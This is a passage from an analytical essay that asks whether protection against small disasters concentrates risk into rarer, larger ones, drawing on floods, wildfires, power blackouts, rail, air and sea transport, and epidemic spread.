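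One of his examples is an oil tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The wreck happened to gash the ship where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat and leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew, perhaps not realising that it was an oil fire, sprayed water on it, which spread it. No designer had meant the tank to affect the engine, but it did because the two were close together.

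Perrow assumes that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings can all be at fault. Safeguards deal with most single failures, but occasionally two or more small ones interact in a way that nobody anticipated. A system with a hundred parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three, so designers cannot study them all. When an unexpected interaction occurs, the operators don't understand what is happening and may make it worse by doing what would normally be right. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work out what is wrong. Extra safeguards don't fully solve the problem, because they add parts that can also fail and interact.

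Three Mile Island fits this account closely. The operators could easily have handled any one of its four failures by itself. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training, which made matters worse. More than half the core melted. All of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not seen what was wrong.

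Complexity and tight coupling both matter. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand how it fails even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone else can take the class if a lecturer is ill. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for quick decisions from the top, but only the people close to the machinery are likely to make sense of an unexpected interaction. Perrow saw no clear way to resolve this conflict except to redesign such systems and accept some loss of efficiency. He wanted to abandon systems that could not be redesigned if their potential for catastrophe was great enough.

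Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent. *Normal Accidents* gives the example of death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." The theory supports the premise that nobody can eliminate failures altogether, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and researchers who study unusually reliable organisations dispute how inevitable these accidents are.

Perrow's own judgments about famous disasters limit what his theory can explain. In 1984 he predicted a major nuclear accident within ten years, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But he later wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident. He thought bad management caused them, and complexity and coupling only made them worse. He said much the same of Bhopal, the deadliest industrial accident he discussed, which he thought people could have prevented.

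He also observed that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser. The jet engine has simpler interactions than the piston engine it replaced, and air traffic controllers loosened their system by separating routes. But he believed that risky systems had also become larger and more numerous, and that more people lived near them.

### Highly optimized tolerance

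Perrow's accidents surprise the designers, but large failures can also result from the best possible design for the dangers its designers expect. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle called this "highly optimized tolerance". In their account, designers have limited protection and sensibly use most of it against common dangers, so rare ones do more harm when they occur.

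In a simplified version of the derivation in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, a designer divides a fixed amount of protection among possible events. Event i has probability pᵢ, receives protection rᵢ and causes a loss of 1/rᵢᵝ, so when β = 1, doubling the protection halves the loss. The designer wants to minimise the expected loss, which is the sum of pᵢ/rᵢᵝ over all events.

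At the best allocation, the last unit of protection spent on each event prevents the same expected loss. Otherwise, the designer could reduce the total expected loss by moving some protection from one event to another. The last unit spent on event i prevents an expected loss of about βpᵢ/rᵢᵝ⁺¹. For this to be equal across all events, rᵢ must be proportional to pᵢ to the power 1/(1 + β). The loss from event i is then proportional to pᵢ to the power −β/(1 + β). With β = 1, an event 10,000 times rarer than another gets a hundredth of the protection and does 100 times the harm.

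Suppose a city has 10,000 ordinary fires a century and one fire of a rare kind. It has 101 units of protection to divide between the two kinds, and the number of houses a fire burns is 100 divided by the number of units assigned to its kind. If the city splits the units evenly, every fire burns about two houses, for a total of about 19,800 houses a century. The split that minimizes total losses assigns 100 units to the ordinary fires and one to the rare kind. Each ordinary fire then burns one house and the rare fire burns 100, for a total of 10,100. The worst fire is about 50 times as large as under the even split, but the city loses about half as many houses.

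So the theory supports "rarer but larger" but does not show that total risk rises. The designer has minimised expected loss, and the great fire accounts for only 1% of it. If the city grows richer and doubles its protection, every fire, including the great one, burns half as many houses. The derivation explains why the remaining failures are so unequal in size.

The danger is that designers get the probabilities wrong. If the rare kind of fire turns out to happen ten times a year, the optimised city will lose 110,000 houses a century, while the city with an even split will lose about 21,800. Progress could therefore raise the total risk if it changed the dangers faster than designers noticed. Protection can also lead people to put more at risk, which this calculation leaves out.

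*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, by Carlson and Doyle, illustrates the idea with an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. A spark lands on one square and burns every tree connected to it. If trees are scattered at random, planting more of them eventually reduces the number that survive, because a single fire can cross most of the forest. A designer can plant much more densely by leaving gaps as firebreaks, mostly where sparks are common. On average, trees then survive a spark on more than 90% of the grid. But one tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and the patches where sparks are rare are very large, so a spark there burns many trees. Carlson and Doyle emphasised that the model did not realistically represent any particular system.

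The simple derivation also assumes part of its result. *Re-inventing Willis*, a review of such models, objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume other power laws to get a power law of failure sizes. For instance, they assumed that loss falls as a power of protection, and a different assumption could give a different pattern of sizes.

The most important reply comes from Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), who point out in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* that the heavy tail appears only if the designer is risk-neutral, caring only about the average yield. When they made the designer averse to large losses, the patches became smaller where sparks were rare. In a forest of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion. Very large fires became much rarer, and fires that destroyed the whole forest became impossible. Newman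 and colleagues caution that this protection could reduce the yield more in other versions of the model.

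## Does preventing small disasters lead to larger ones?

A real forest keeps growing, unlike Carlson and Doyle's imaginary one, so every fire that a crew puts out leaves more wood for a later fire to burn. People also build on land that a levee (an embankment beside a river or the sea) keeps dry, and electricity customers use up the spare capacity of a reliable grid. If these changes happen fast enough, protection against small disasters postpones the harm and concentrates it in a large one.

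### Floods

The geographer Gilbert White gave the classic account in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945). His best-known line, quoted in the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, is "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." White wanted to keep buildings off floodplains as well as control floods.

A levee stops floods below a certain height. People then keep building homes and factories behind it, so if an unusually high flood spills over the levee or water breaks through a weak spot, it reaches more of them than it would have if nobody had built the levee. Researchers call this the levee effect.

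Towns grow with or without levees, so new houses behind a levee don't prove that the levee attracted them. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares urban growth behind thousands of American levee systems with growth in the surrounding counties. It uses about 70 years of annual land-use maps, aligned by the year each levee was built. After construction, growth sped up more behind the levees than in the counties, especially in the central and western states. The comparison accounts for county-wide growth, but it can't rule out that officials put levees where they already expected people to build. It also measures built-up land, not flood losses.

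In the Netherlands, the urban area that a flood could reach grew sixfold during the twentieth century, according to *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* (Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues, 2018), a review of the levee effect. Much of that growth would probably have happened without any levees, so the share of urban land that lies in flood-prone areas is more informative. That share dropped substantially after the catastrophic flood of 1953, then rose from about 27% to about 31% in recent decades, as the country built the Delta Works and other defences.

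The review concludes that this growth offset only part of the fall in Dutch flood risk, so expected losses fell even though the worst possible loss rose. For example, if better levees made floods twenty times rarer while the property behind them grew sixfold, the expected loss would fall by 70%, but a flood that got through would destroy six times as much.

The 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, and no Dutch flood since has killed nearly as many. The lives saved are a strong reason to have levees, but we can learn little from this record about how bad the worst flood would be. The Dutch built their present levees to withstand floods that come once in 500 to 10,000 years, so we would expect seventy years without a disaster however severe the eventual flood turns out to be.

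In other places the total risk may have risen too. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can happen decades after a levee is built, and they list New Orleans, where the levees failed in 2005, as an example of the levee effect. But they acknowledge that the case studies use very different methods, and that it is still unclear which conditions produce the effect or how strong it is.

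Levees may also make people less careful. In a survey of flood-prone communities in northeastern Italy, informed residents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. On average, they gave 4.49 to the statement that protective works made villagers feel safe, and 3.92 to the statement that the works eliminated the possibility of serious damage. But studies in Germany and France found that households in protected areas can take more precautions than those in unprotected areas. Protected German households were also more likely to have flood insurance, because of how the country's insurance system works. Complacency therefore seems to depend a lot on what people hear about the remaining danger and on who pays for the damage.

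A city might reasonably allow building behind a levee, accepting a larger possible loss in return for decades of higher income. Coastal land can be valuable because it is close to ports and jobs, and governments often build flood defences partly so that people can use it. Building becomes a problem when it exceeds what the planners allowed for, or when it makes a still higher levee worth paying for, which attracts more building.

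The obvious remedy is to limit building, and Ding and colleagues think that American laws and regulations may have gradually reversed the levee effect. But such limits can also shift building to land just outside the restricted area, which larger floods can still reach. American rules concentrate on the "100-year floodplain", where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. In *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, Georgina Sanchez of North Carolina State University and her colleagues found that 24% of the country's developed land is in the zones right next to this floodplain. They project that about 22% of growth between 2020 and 2060 will be within 250 metres of its boundary.

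### Wildfires

Firefighting can make the remaining fires more severe in two ways. The familiar one is that unburned brush and dead wood accumulate until a fire starts on a hot, windy day, when crews can't contain it. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the suppression paradox. Their paper focuses on a second effect, the suppression bias, which doesn't depend on fuel building up. Crews put out mild fires far more easily than fierce ones, so the fires that remain are mostly fierce.

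The bias is partly arithmetic. Suppose that, without firefighting, mild and severe fires would each burn 1,000 hectares of a forest in a decade. If crews prevent 80% of the mild burning but only 10% of the severe burning, 200 hectares burn mildly and 900 severely. Severe fires' share of the burned area rises from 50% to 82%, even though they burn less land than before.

Kreider and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 1,000 fires, each with its own starting day and weather, under each of five policies. One policy left the fire alone. Three sent crews after one, two or four hours and then fought any fires that escaped them. The fifth, a "progressive" policy, sent no early crews and later fought intense burning harder than mild burning. They repeated this 40 times at each of 25 levels of dryness, for five million simulated fires, and ran another five million with different amounts of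 fuel.

When crews arrived after one hour, the share of a fire that burned at high severity averaged more than twice the share with no firefighting. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from zero to three, an increase that would take about 102 years of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario without firefighting. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. The pattern in American records is similar, with 1% of fires accounting for 98% of the area burned.

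These are large effects, but they don't show that firefighting makes the worst fires worse. In the simulation, past fires had no influence on later ones, and crews could only make a given fire smaller. Firefighting therefore raised average severity by removing mild burning, and it reduced the total area burned. Kreider and colleagues compare the result to over-prescribing antibiotics, which lets resistant bacteria multiply by killing their rivals. Putting out mild fires, however, makes severe fires worse only through the fuel it leaves unburned.

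The simulation does show how quickly burned area could grow from a low starting point. As the climate dried, burned area rose by 5.0% a year under the strongest firefighting and 1.8% a year with none, so it doubled in 14 years instead of 39. Crews keep the burned area small in moderate weather, but they lose that advantage as extreme weather becomes more common. When fuel built up instead, burned area doubled in 19 years under the strongest firefighting and 94 years with none. This comparison assumed that fuel built up at the same rate in both cases. Real forests gain fuel faster where crews put fires out, so Kreider and colleagues may have underestimated the total effect of suppression.

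An earlier simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013), is more favourable to firefighting. Strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%, with little difference between climate scenarios. It also reduced the share of the burned area that came from large fires, which was 82–85% without suppression. The two simulations make different assumptions about how well crews can fight large fires, which may determine whether large fires still dominate under suppression.

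The usual remedy is for land managers to light prescribed burns in mild weather to use up fuel, or to let a natural fire spread if it is burning gently and far from houses. In the simulation by Kreider and colleagues, the progressive policy reduced the share that burned severely by about 15–17% compared with no firefighting at all. Allowing more fire is hard in practice because people downwind would breathe light smoke more often, residents generally expect crews to put out every fire, and some fires that start gently will escape. Drier weather and new houses in the woods also leave fewer occasions when it is safe to let a fire burn.

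### Blackouts

A power grid with spare capacity can lose a line without overloading the others. According to *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007), growing demand tends to use up that capacity until blackouts force utilities to add more.

The risk of a large cascade rises suddenly with load. One of their models has 1,000 identical components, each of which passes a fixed amount of load to all the others when it fails. If the average load is 60% of the level at which a component fails, a small disturbance causes no failures 61% of the time, and very large cascades are rare. At 80%, cascades of every size occur, and their sizes follow a power law. At 90%, all 1,000 components fail 80% of the time. The average load at which large cascades begin is called the critical point.

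Dobson and colleagues argue that ordinary decisions push a power grid towards its critical point, even though utilities don't want to run it there. When the grid is well below that point, blackouts are rare and spare capacity looks wasteful, so the load grows, by about 2% a year in their account. When it is well above, frequent blackouts lead engineers to strengthen the lines that failed. The two pressures balance near the critical point. Physicists call this kind of drift self-organised criticality.

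They tested the idea in a model called OPA. In the model, demand rises slowly, lines fail at random, and overloaded lines may fail too. After each blackout, the limits of the lines involved are raised. Over time, the average line's load settled at about 70% of its limit. On two test networks, the pattern of blackout sizes resembled North American records from 1984 to 1998.

Next, they changed the model so that whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded, those overloads caused no further failures. Small outages became less common, but after the grid had settled into its new balance, large outages were more common than before. Fewer small blackouts led to fewer upgrades, so the grid carried more load relative to its strength when something serious went wrong.

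Of the three cases, this one shows most clearly how preventing small failures can lead to larger ones, but it has the least direct evidence because the result comes from a model. Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to this balance. The mechanism also depends on growing demand, and American electricity use hardly grew in the decade after their paper.

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American Blackout Time Series Statistics and Implications for Blackout Risk*, found that large blackouts contribute more risk than medium-sized ones in the western North American grid. But a heavy tail can have several causes. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, studied 19 years of North American blackouts and found that their number varied with the season and that the gaps between them did not follow the expected pattern.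 They concluded that the sandpile, the standard model of self-organised criticality, might be a poor guide to blackouts. Their finding is weaker evidence against the idea of slow load growth, since the weather could determine when an overstretched grid fails even if it didn't cause the overstretching.

A more serious challenge comes from Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*. They think blackouts vary so much in size because cities do. A failure cuts off part of the grid, and the number of people without power depends mainly on the largest city in that part. In American data, the sizes of cities and of blackouts have similar tail exponents, both high enough for the average to be finite. In their simulations of the German grid, most blackouts looked very different from a long chain of small failures. Nearly 98% involved only one such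 split when lines were allowed up to 70% of their emergency limits, and 90% did when lines were allowed up to 90%.

If they are right, past upgrades didn't create the heavy tail, and future ones won't do much to remove it. With the exponent of 1.37 they chose for city sizes, their formula implies that lowering the permitted load from 90% to 70% of the emergency limit would make very large blackouts only about 30% less frequent, provided the grid still split in the same places. They suggest spending more on local generators and storage so that hospitals and factories can get through a blackout of a certain length.

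Dobson and colleagues would instead measure how close a grid is to its critical point and limit how close operators may take it, just as operators already limit the heat in a line. The two remedies are compatible. While the cause of the heavy tail is in dispute, local supply seems the safer investment because it helps under either explanation.

### When does prevention backfire?

Prevention raises the expected loss only if exposure or fuel builds up faster than protection improves. Suppose a levee makes floods ten times rarer, and the property behind it grows 2% a year faster than it would have without the levee. The expected loss drops by 90% at first, then rises, and after about 116 years it exceeds what it would have been without the levee. If the extra growth is 5% a year, this takes only 47 years. In general, the time is ln k / ln(1 + g) years, where k is the factor by which the levee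 cuts the frequency of floods and g is the extra growth per year.

Raising the levee again before then increases k and delays that point further. Limits on building reduce g, and if g is zero, the levee never backfires. Prescribed burning does the same in a forest by removing fuel before it builds up. Grid operators can strengthen power lines as demand grows, whereas operators in the OPA model do so only after a blackout.

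The condition is much easier to meet for the very worst events. A levee built for the hundred-year flood does almost nothing against a thousand-year flood, which pours over the top. That flood comes as often as it did before, and every extra house behind the levee adds to the damage it can do. The chance of a catastrophic loss can therefore start rising as soon as people move in, more than a century before the levee becomes a mistake judged by expected loss.

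## Has faster and denser transport made disasters worse?

Vehicles have grown larger and faster for two centuries, and accident records cover much of that time. So transport is one of the few fields where we can check premise 4, that failures do not become rare enough to make up for their greater size. A fall in deaths per journey isn't enough to test this premise, because it could come from rarer accidents, smaller ones or both.

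### Railways

Charles Francis Adams Jr., who had spent ten years as a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts, thought the safety of trains was more remarkable than their danger. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), he used French records to estimate that accidents per passenger carried had been about sixty times as common on stagecoaches as on the railways of his own day. Neither Massachusetts nor England had comparable coach records, so the figure is rough. Adams thought most people believed the opposite because coach accidents had attracted little notice, while train wrecks filled the newspapers.

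Between 1871 and 1879, passengers made about 303 million train journeys in Massachusetts, and 51 passengers died from causes they could not have prevented, or about one per six million journeys. Two accidents, at Revere in 1871 and Wollaston in 1878, caused nearly all of these deaths. In the seven years between them, only two passengers died in about 240 million journeys. Anyone who estimated the risk from those years alone would have put it at one death per 120 million journeys, a twentieth of the rate for the whole period.

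At Revere, an express ran into the back of a slower train and killed 29 people. Adams thought that an air brake on the express or better tail-lights on the slower train would have prevented the collision. All but one of the state's railroads had until then practically ignored both the air brake and the Miller platform, a design that kept cars from crushing into one another. By 1878 nearly every railroad in the state used both. British companies were slower to act. A derailment on the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1836 killed nobody and led to no changes, and companies began to fit train brakes widely only after a similar derailment killed 34 people at Shipton in 1874.

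The Wollaston accident showed the limits of the new equipment. The air brake of the time worked well on trains of about twelve cars, but this excursion train had more than twenty. When the front of the train left the rails, the barely slowed cars at the back crushed the ones ahead of them, and about 20 people died. Two years earlier, a 14-car train on the same railroad had hit a freight locomotive at about 20 miles an hour without hurting any passengers. Adams attributed the difference to the weight of the extra cars. The railroad had lengthened its trains faster than it had improved their brakes, as premise 4 describes.

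Modern European records allow a better test, because they cover both how often trains crash and how many people die when they do. Andrew Evans, who compiled them and is one of the two critics of F-N limits, found in *Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways* (2011) that fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 6.3% a year between 1990 and 2009. The average fatal accident killed 4.1 people, with no apparent long-term change. His update to 2019, as summarised by PACTS, a British transport safety council, puts the total fall since 1990 at 78%. He estimated that by then there were on average 3.9 fatal accidents and 16.4 deaths a year, or 4.2 deaths per accident.

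European train crashes therefore became much rarer without becoming worse on average. If the mix of large and small crashes also stayed the same, the chances of both fell by about the same proportion, and the whole F-N curve moved down. If the winding spring argument is right, the curve should tilt instead, with small accidents becoming rarer while large ones persist. An average of four deaths per crash can't rule that out, since crashes that kill fifty people are too rare to form a clear trend.

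Automatic train protection explains part of the improvement. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) reports that trains passing red signals caused 40% of the accidents in the 1990s and 21% in the 2010s. Evans attributes this drop to systems that stop the train if the driver does not.

The largest train crashes have also become rarer over the long run, but the last few years have been bad. ERA (2024), the EU's railway agency, found that accidents killing five or more people have generally become less frequent since 1980. Europe had none in 2018, 2020 or 2021, then five in 2022 and 2023, including the collision at Tempi in Greece that killed 57. In January 2026, a high-speed train derailed at Adamuz in southern Spain and crossed into the path of another, killing 46 people. *Railway track broke day before train accident that killed 46* (Blasco and Blackburn, 2026)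 describes a police report that found the rail had broken the previous evening. The signalling system registered an electrical change consistent with a break, but nobody had set it to raise an alarm, because such readings were unreliable.

The crashes at Tempi and Adamuz together killed as many people as would be expected in six years from Evans's estimate. That could be bad luck or a sign that progress has stalled, and there are too few crashes to tell. Each of the two killed roughly as many people as the Versailles crash of 1842, although the trains at Adamuz were far faster and heavier. The worst European crash of recent decades, at Eschede in Germany in 1998, killed 101.

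Crashes like these cause only a small part of the harm on railways. Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, attributes about 3% of railway deaths, excluding suicides, to train accidents. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) counts 750 deaths in 2024, about two-thirds of them among people on the tracks without permission and a quarter at level crossings. A railway operator trying to reduce its expected loss would therefore spend heavily on fences and bridges, while one more concerned with preventing a catastrophe would spend more on signals and track.

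The same conflict affects the choice between trains and cars. ERA estimates that a car occupant is 30 times as likely to die as a train passenger over the same distance. Moving people from cars to trains saves many lives but also makes a disaster like Tempi possible.

### Aircraft

The Boeing 747 could carry more than twice as many people as earlier jets when it entered service in 1970. Seven years later, two of them collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife and 583 people died, still the highest toll of any aviation accident. A bomb at a nearby airport had forced several large aircraft to divert to Tenerife, where they blocked the taxiway, so other planes had to taxi on the runway. Crowding helped cause the collision, and the size of the aircraft raised the death toll.

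The largest airliners have grown much less since then. The Airbus A380 can seat more than 800 people and has had no fatal accident, but Airbus stopped making it in 2021 because airlines preferred smaller, more efficient jets.

Meanwhile, flying became far safer. Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his worldwide results:

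| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold. By the break-even rule, the average flight would have had to carry 39 times as many people as before to cancel this out. Flights in 2025 carried about 130 passengers on average, so flights in the 1970s would have had to average only three or four. But the gains are uneven, and in 2018–22 passengers in the countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group.

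ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 387 deaths among nearly five billion passengers in 2025. At the 1968–77 death rate, the same traffic would have led to about 14,000 deaths. But the change from 2024 looks like a case of accidents becoming rarer but worse. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four while deaths rose from 296 to 387, so the average number of deaths per fatal accident rose from about 30 to about 97.

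That result came from one crash, in which an Air India jet came down just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people on board and on the ground. The other three fatal accidents killed an average of 42 people each. With so few accidents, a single one can triple the average severity, so a change from one year to the next is almost no evidence about the trend.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, uses broader definitions and counts eight fatal accidents in 2025. Its five-year averages are more useful than either single-year count. They fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25. IATA also publishes a "fatality risk" that does not depend on how many people were on board. A crash that kills all ten people on a small plane adds as much to this measure as one that kills all 500 on a large one. That is reasonable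 for a traveller deciding whether to fly, but the measure would not show a shift towards larger disasters.

An aircraft's size limits how many of its passengers one crash can kill, but the failure of a shared system can endanger many aircraft at once. Satellite navigation is a possible source of such a common-mode failure because airliners everywhere use it. IATA found that reported incidents of false GPS signals rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, though it thinks flights are safe for now because crews have other ways to navigate. Records of past crashes would not reveal this risk.

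### Ships

The Titanic had about 2,200 people aboard when it sank in 1912, and about 1,500 died. The largest cruise ships now carry nearly 10,000 people, including crew. No cruise ship that large has sunk, so nobody knows how many would escape. The Costa Concordia hit rocks off Italy in 2012 with about 4,200 people aboard, and 32 died. It came to rest beside an island, and similar damage far out at sea could have been much worse.

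The deadliest peacetime shipwreck involved a fairly small vessel, the Philippine ferry Doña Paz, which collided with a tanker in 1987. Both ships caught fire. The ferry was licensed to carry about 1,500 passengers, but more than 4,000 people probably died. Overcrowding and poor enforcement did more to raise the toll than any advance in shipbuilding.

Cargo ships put fewer lives at risk but a great deal of property. The largest container ships of 1968 held about 1,500 standard containers, and today's hold about 24,000. Over the same period, sinkings became much rarer. The *Safety and Shipping Review 2025*, from the insurer Allianz, counted 27 large ships lost in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the 1990s. But most lost ships are much smaller than the largest container ships, so the count doesn't show whether the largest are safe enough to justify their size.

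Two ship collisions with the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore are an unusually direct illustration of how ship size affects the severity of an accident. In 1980, a container ship hit the bridge and caused only minor damage. In March 2024, the Dali, which was about ten times as large, lost power and hit the bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six workers. American investigators traced the ship's first blackout to one loose wire. As of late 2025, Maryland estimated that a new bridge would cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. The port had benefited from larger ships for decades, while the bridge's protection stayed much the same.

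A ship can also do enormous damage without hurting anyone. The Ever Given, which is 400 metres long, ran aground across the Suez Canal in March 2021 and blocked it for six days while hundreds of ships waited. A shorter ship could not have become wedged against both banks. The loss was mostly delay, though, and much of the delayed trade eventually arrived.

Oil tankers are the best case for the other side. ITOPF, an industry body that advises on spills, has counted those from tankers since 1970. The table uses its rounded figures. A large spill is one of more than 700 tonnes.

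| Decade | Large spills a year | Oil lost in the decade, all recorded spills (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 25 | 3.2 million |
| 1980s | 9 | 1.2 million |
| 1990s | 8 | 1.1 million |
| 2000s | 3 | 0.2 million |
| 2010s | 2 | 0.16 million |

Seaborne oil trade roughly doubled between 1970 and 2019, while large spills became less than a tenth as frequent. The oil lost per large spill also fell, from about 13,000 tonnes in the 1970s to about 9,000 in the 2010s. The largest tanker spill, 287,000 tonnes from the Atlantic Empress off Tobago, happened in 1979.

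International rules reduced both the frequency and severity of tanker spills. They required double hulls, so that a scrape need not release oil, and limited the size of each cargo tank, so that one hole releases less of the ship's oil. These rules still let the tanker industry keep most of the savings from large ships.

Large oil spills remain a risk. A single accident, in which the Sanchi collided with another ship and sank off China in 2018, accounts for about two-thirds of the oil lost from tankers in the 2010s. ITOPF counted six large spills in 2024, well above the recent average. Old tankers that carry sanctioned oil are often poorly maintained and have doubtful insurance, and they could reverse some of the improvement.

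### Smallpox in Hawaii

Crashes and sinkings mostly harm people on board or nearby. But an infected passenger can start an outbreak that kills people who have never travelled, so the size of the vehicle doesn't limit the death toll.

The Charles Mallory reached Honolulu on 10 February 1853 with smallpox on board, only 13 days after leaving San Francisco. Dickey argues that Hawaii's distance had protected it until ships became this fast. Smallpox usually takes about 12 days to cause symptoms, and patients can then infect others for about three weeks. On a slow ship with few people who could still catch it, the disease might die out before the ship reached land. On a 13-day voyage, someone infected just before departure could arrive when their symptoms had barely begun.

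Dickey greatly overstates the epidemic's toll in claiming that it halved the population of Oahu and killed a fifth of Hawaii's people. Officials recorded just under 2,500 deaths, and historians who allow for unreported ones commonly put the total at 5,000 or 6,000, which is 6% to 8% of the kingdom's roughly 80,000 people. Census figures compiled by Robert Schmitt, Hawaii's state statistician, show that Oahu's population fell by a quarter, from about 25,400 in 1850 to 19,100 at the end of 1853. That fall includes losses from migration and other diseases.

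The ship's part in the epidemic is also doubtful. Officials quarantined the Charles Mallory, and Honolulu's outbreak was discovered only in May, three months later. Another arrival from San Francisco may well have brought the disease. The case still supports a weaker version of Dickey's claim, because frequent, fast traffic with California gave smallpox many chances to reach Honolulu.

Samoa offers firmer evidence that one ship can cause a catastrophe. In November 1918 the steamer Talune brought influenza from Auckland to Western Samoa, where about a fifth of the population died. Nearby American Samoa kept ships out and recorded no deaths from the disease. The two territories had similar populations and access to the same new technology, so the difference in policy probably explains most of the difference in deaths.

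### How air travel changes an outbreak

Air travel can shorten a journey from weeks to hours, but extra speed matters less once a trip takes less time than a disease needs to cause symptoms, because an infected passenger can then arrive still feeling well. Steamships were already that fast on many routes. The 1918 influenza travelled around the world by ship and train and killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3% of humanity.

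The number of travellers then matters more. Suppose cases in the first city double every four days, and a fixed share of its residents fly abroad each day. If a tenth as many people fly, the outbreak must become ten times larger before it exports the same number of cases. That takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 days. In general, reducing travel by a factor of k delays the spread by log₂ k doubling times. A 99% reduction delays it by less than four weeks.

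COVID-19 shows how short that time can be. China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. When the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020, it had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) used a model to estimate that the ban on travel out of Wuhan slowed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already left. It estimated a larger effect abroad, where the ban cut imported cases by nearly 80% until mid-February.

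A delay of weeks can still save many lives if people use it to prepare hospitals or reduce contact. New Zealand closed its border early and kept COVID-19 mostly out until nearly all adults were vaccinated. But in a densely connected world, many countries must prepare within the same few weeks, and they compete for the same masks, ventilators and specialists. A slower pandemic would let countries that have recovered help those not yet hit.

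Barnett's study also estimates that infections caught on aircraft led to about 4,760 COVID-19 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, according to MIT News. Most of those who died probably caught the virus from a passenger rather than on a flight themselves. The estimate leaves out the larger effect of aircraft carrying already infected people to places the virus had not reached.

The virus would probably have spread by land and sea without aviation, as influenza did in 1918, so aviation isn't to blame for the whole pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's people, a far smaller share than in 1918. This shows that faster travel need not produce a deadlier pandemic, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of aircraft because the viruses and the medicine available also differed.

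### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled data on several hundred epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity by dividing its deaths by the world's population and by how long it lasted. Their main analysis stopped at 1945, before antibiotics and modern vaccines became widespread, and left out diseases that were still active.

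A single heavy-tailed distribution fitted epidemic intensities that varied by a factor of 10,000. Its tail exponent α was about 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about one-fifth as likely. With α below 1, past averages are a poor guide to future losses.

The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza varied between about 0.3% and 1.9% over the period, because the number of epidemics per year changed a great deal. The recent chance of one like COVID-19 was about 2% a year. If that stayed constant, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 64%.

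These results give the winding spring argument limited support. They confirm that epidemics can be vastly larger than usual, but a single distribution of intensities fitted the whole period, from sailing ships to steamers and railways. If faster transport had steadily made epidemics more intense, the later ones would probably fit that distribution badly. The effect could still be too small to detect in patchy historical records, and the main analysis ends before mass air travel.

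Dividing by population also hides growth in the number of deaths. An epidemic that killed one person in a thousand would have killed about 550,000 people in 1600 and about eight million today. Today's epidemic would be the worse disaster if what matters is the number of deaths rather than the share of humanity lost.

Marani and colleagues also warn that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could rise up to threefold in the coming decades. They base this projection on other research into how often new diseases pass from animals to people as land use and the environment change. Transport can spread such a disease, but the predicted increase comes from more outbreaks starting rather than from each one travelling further.

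### Can frequent travel prevent pandemics?

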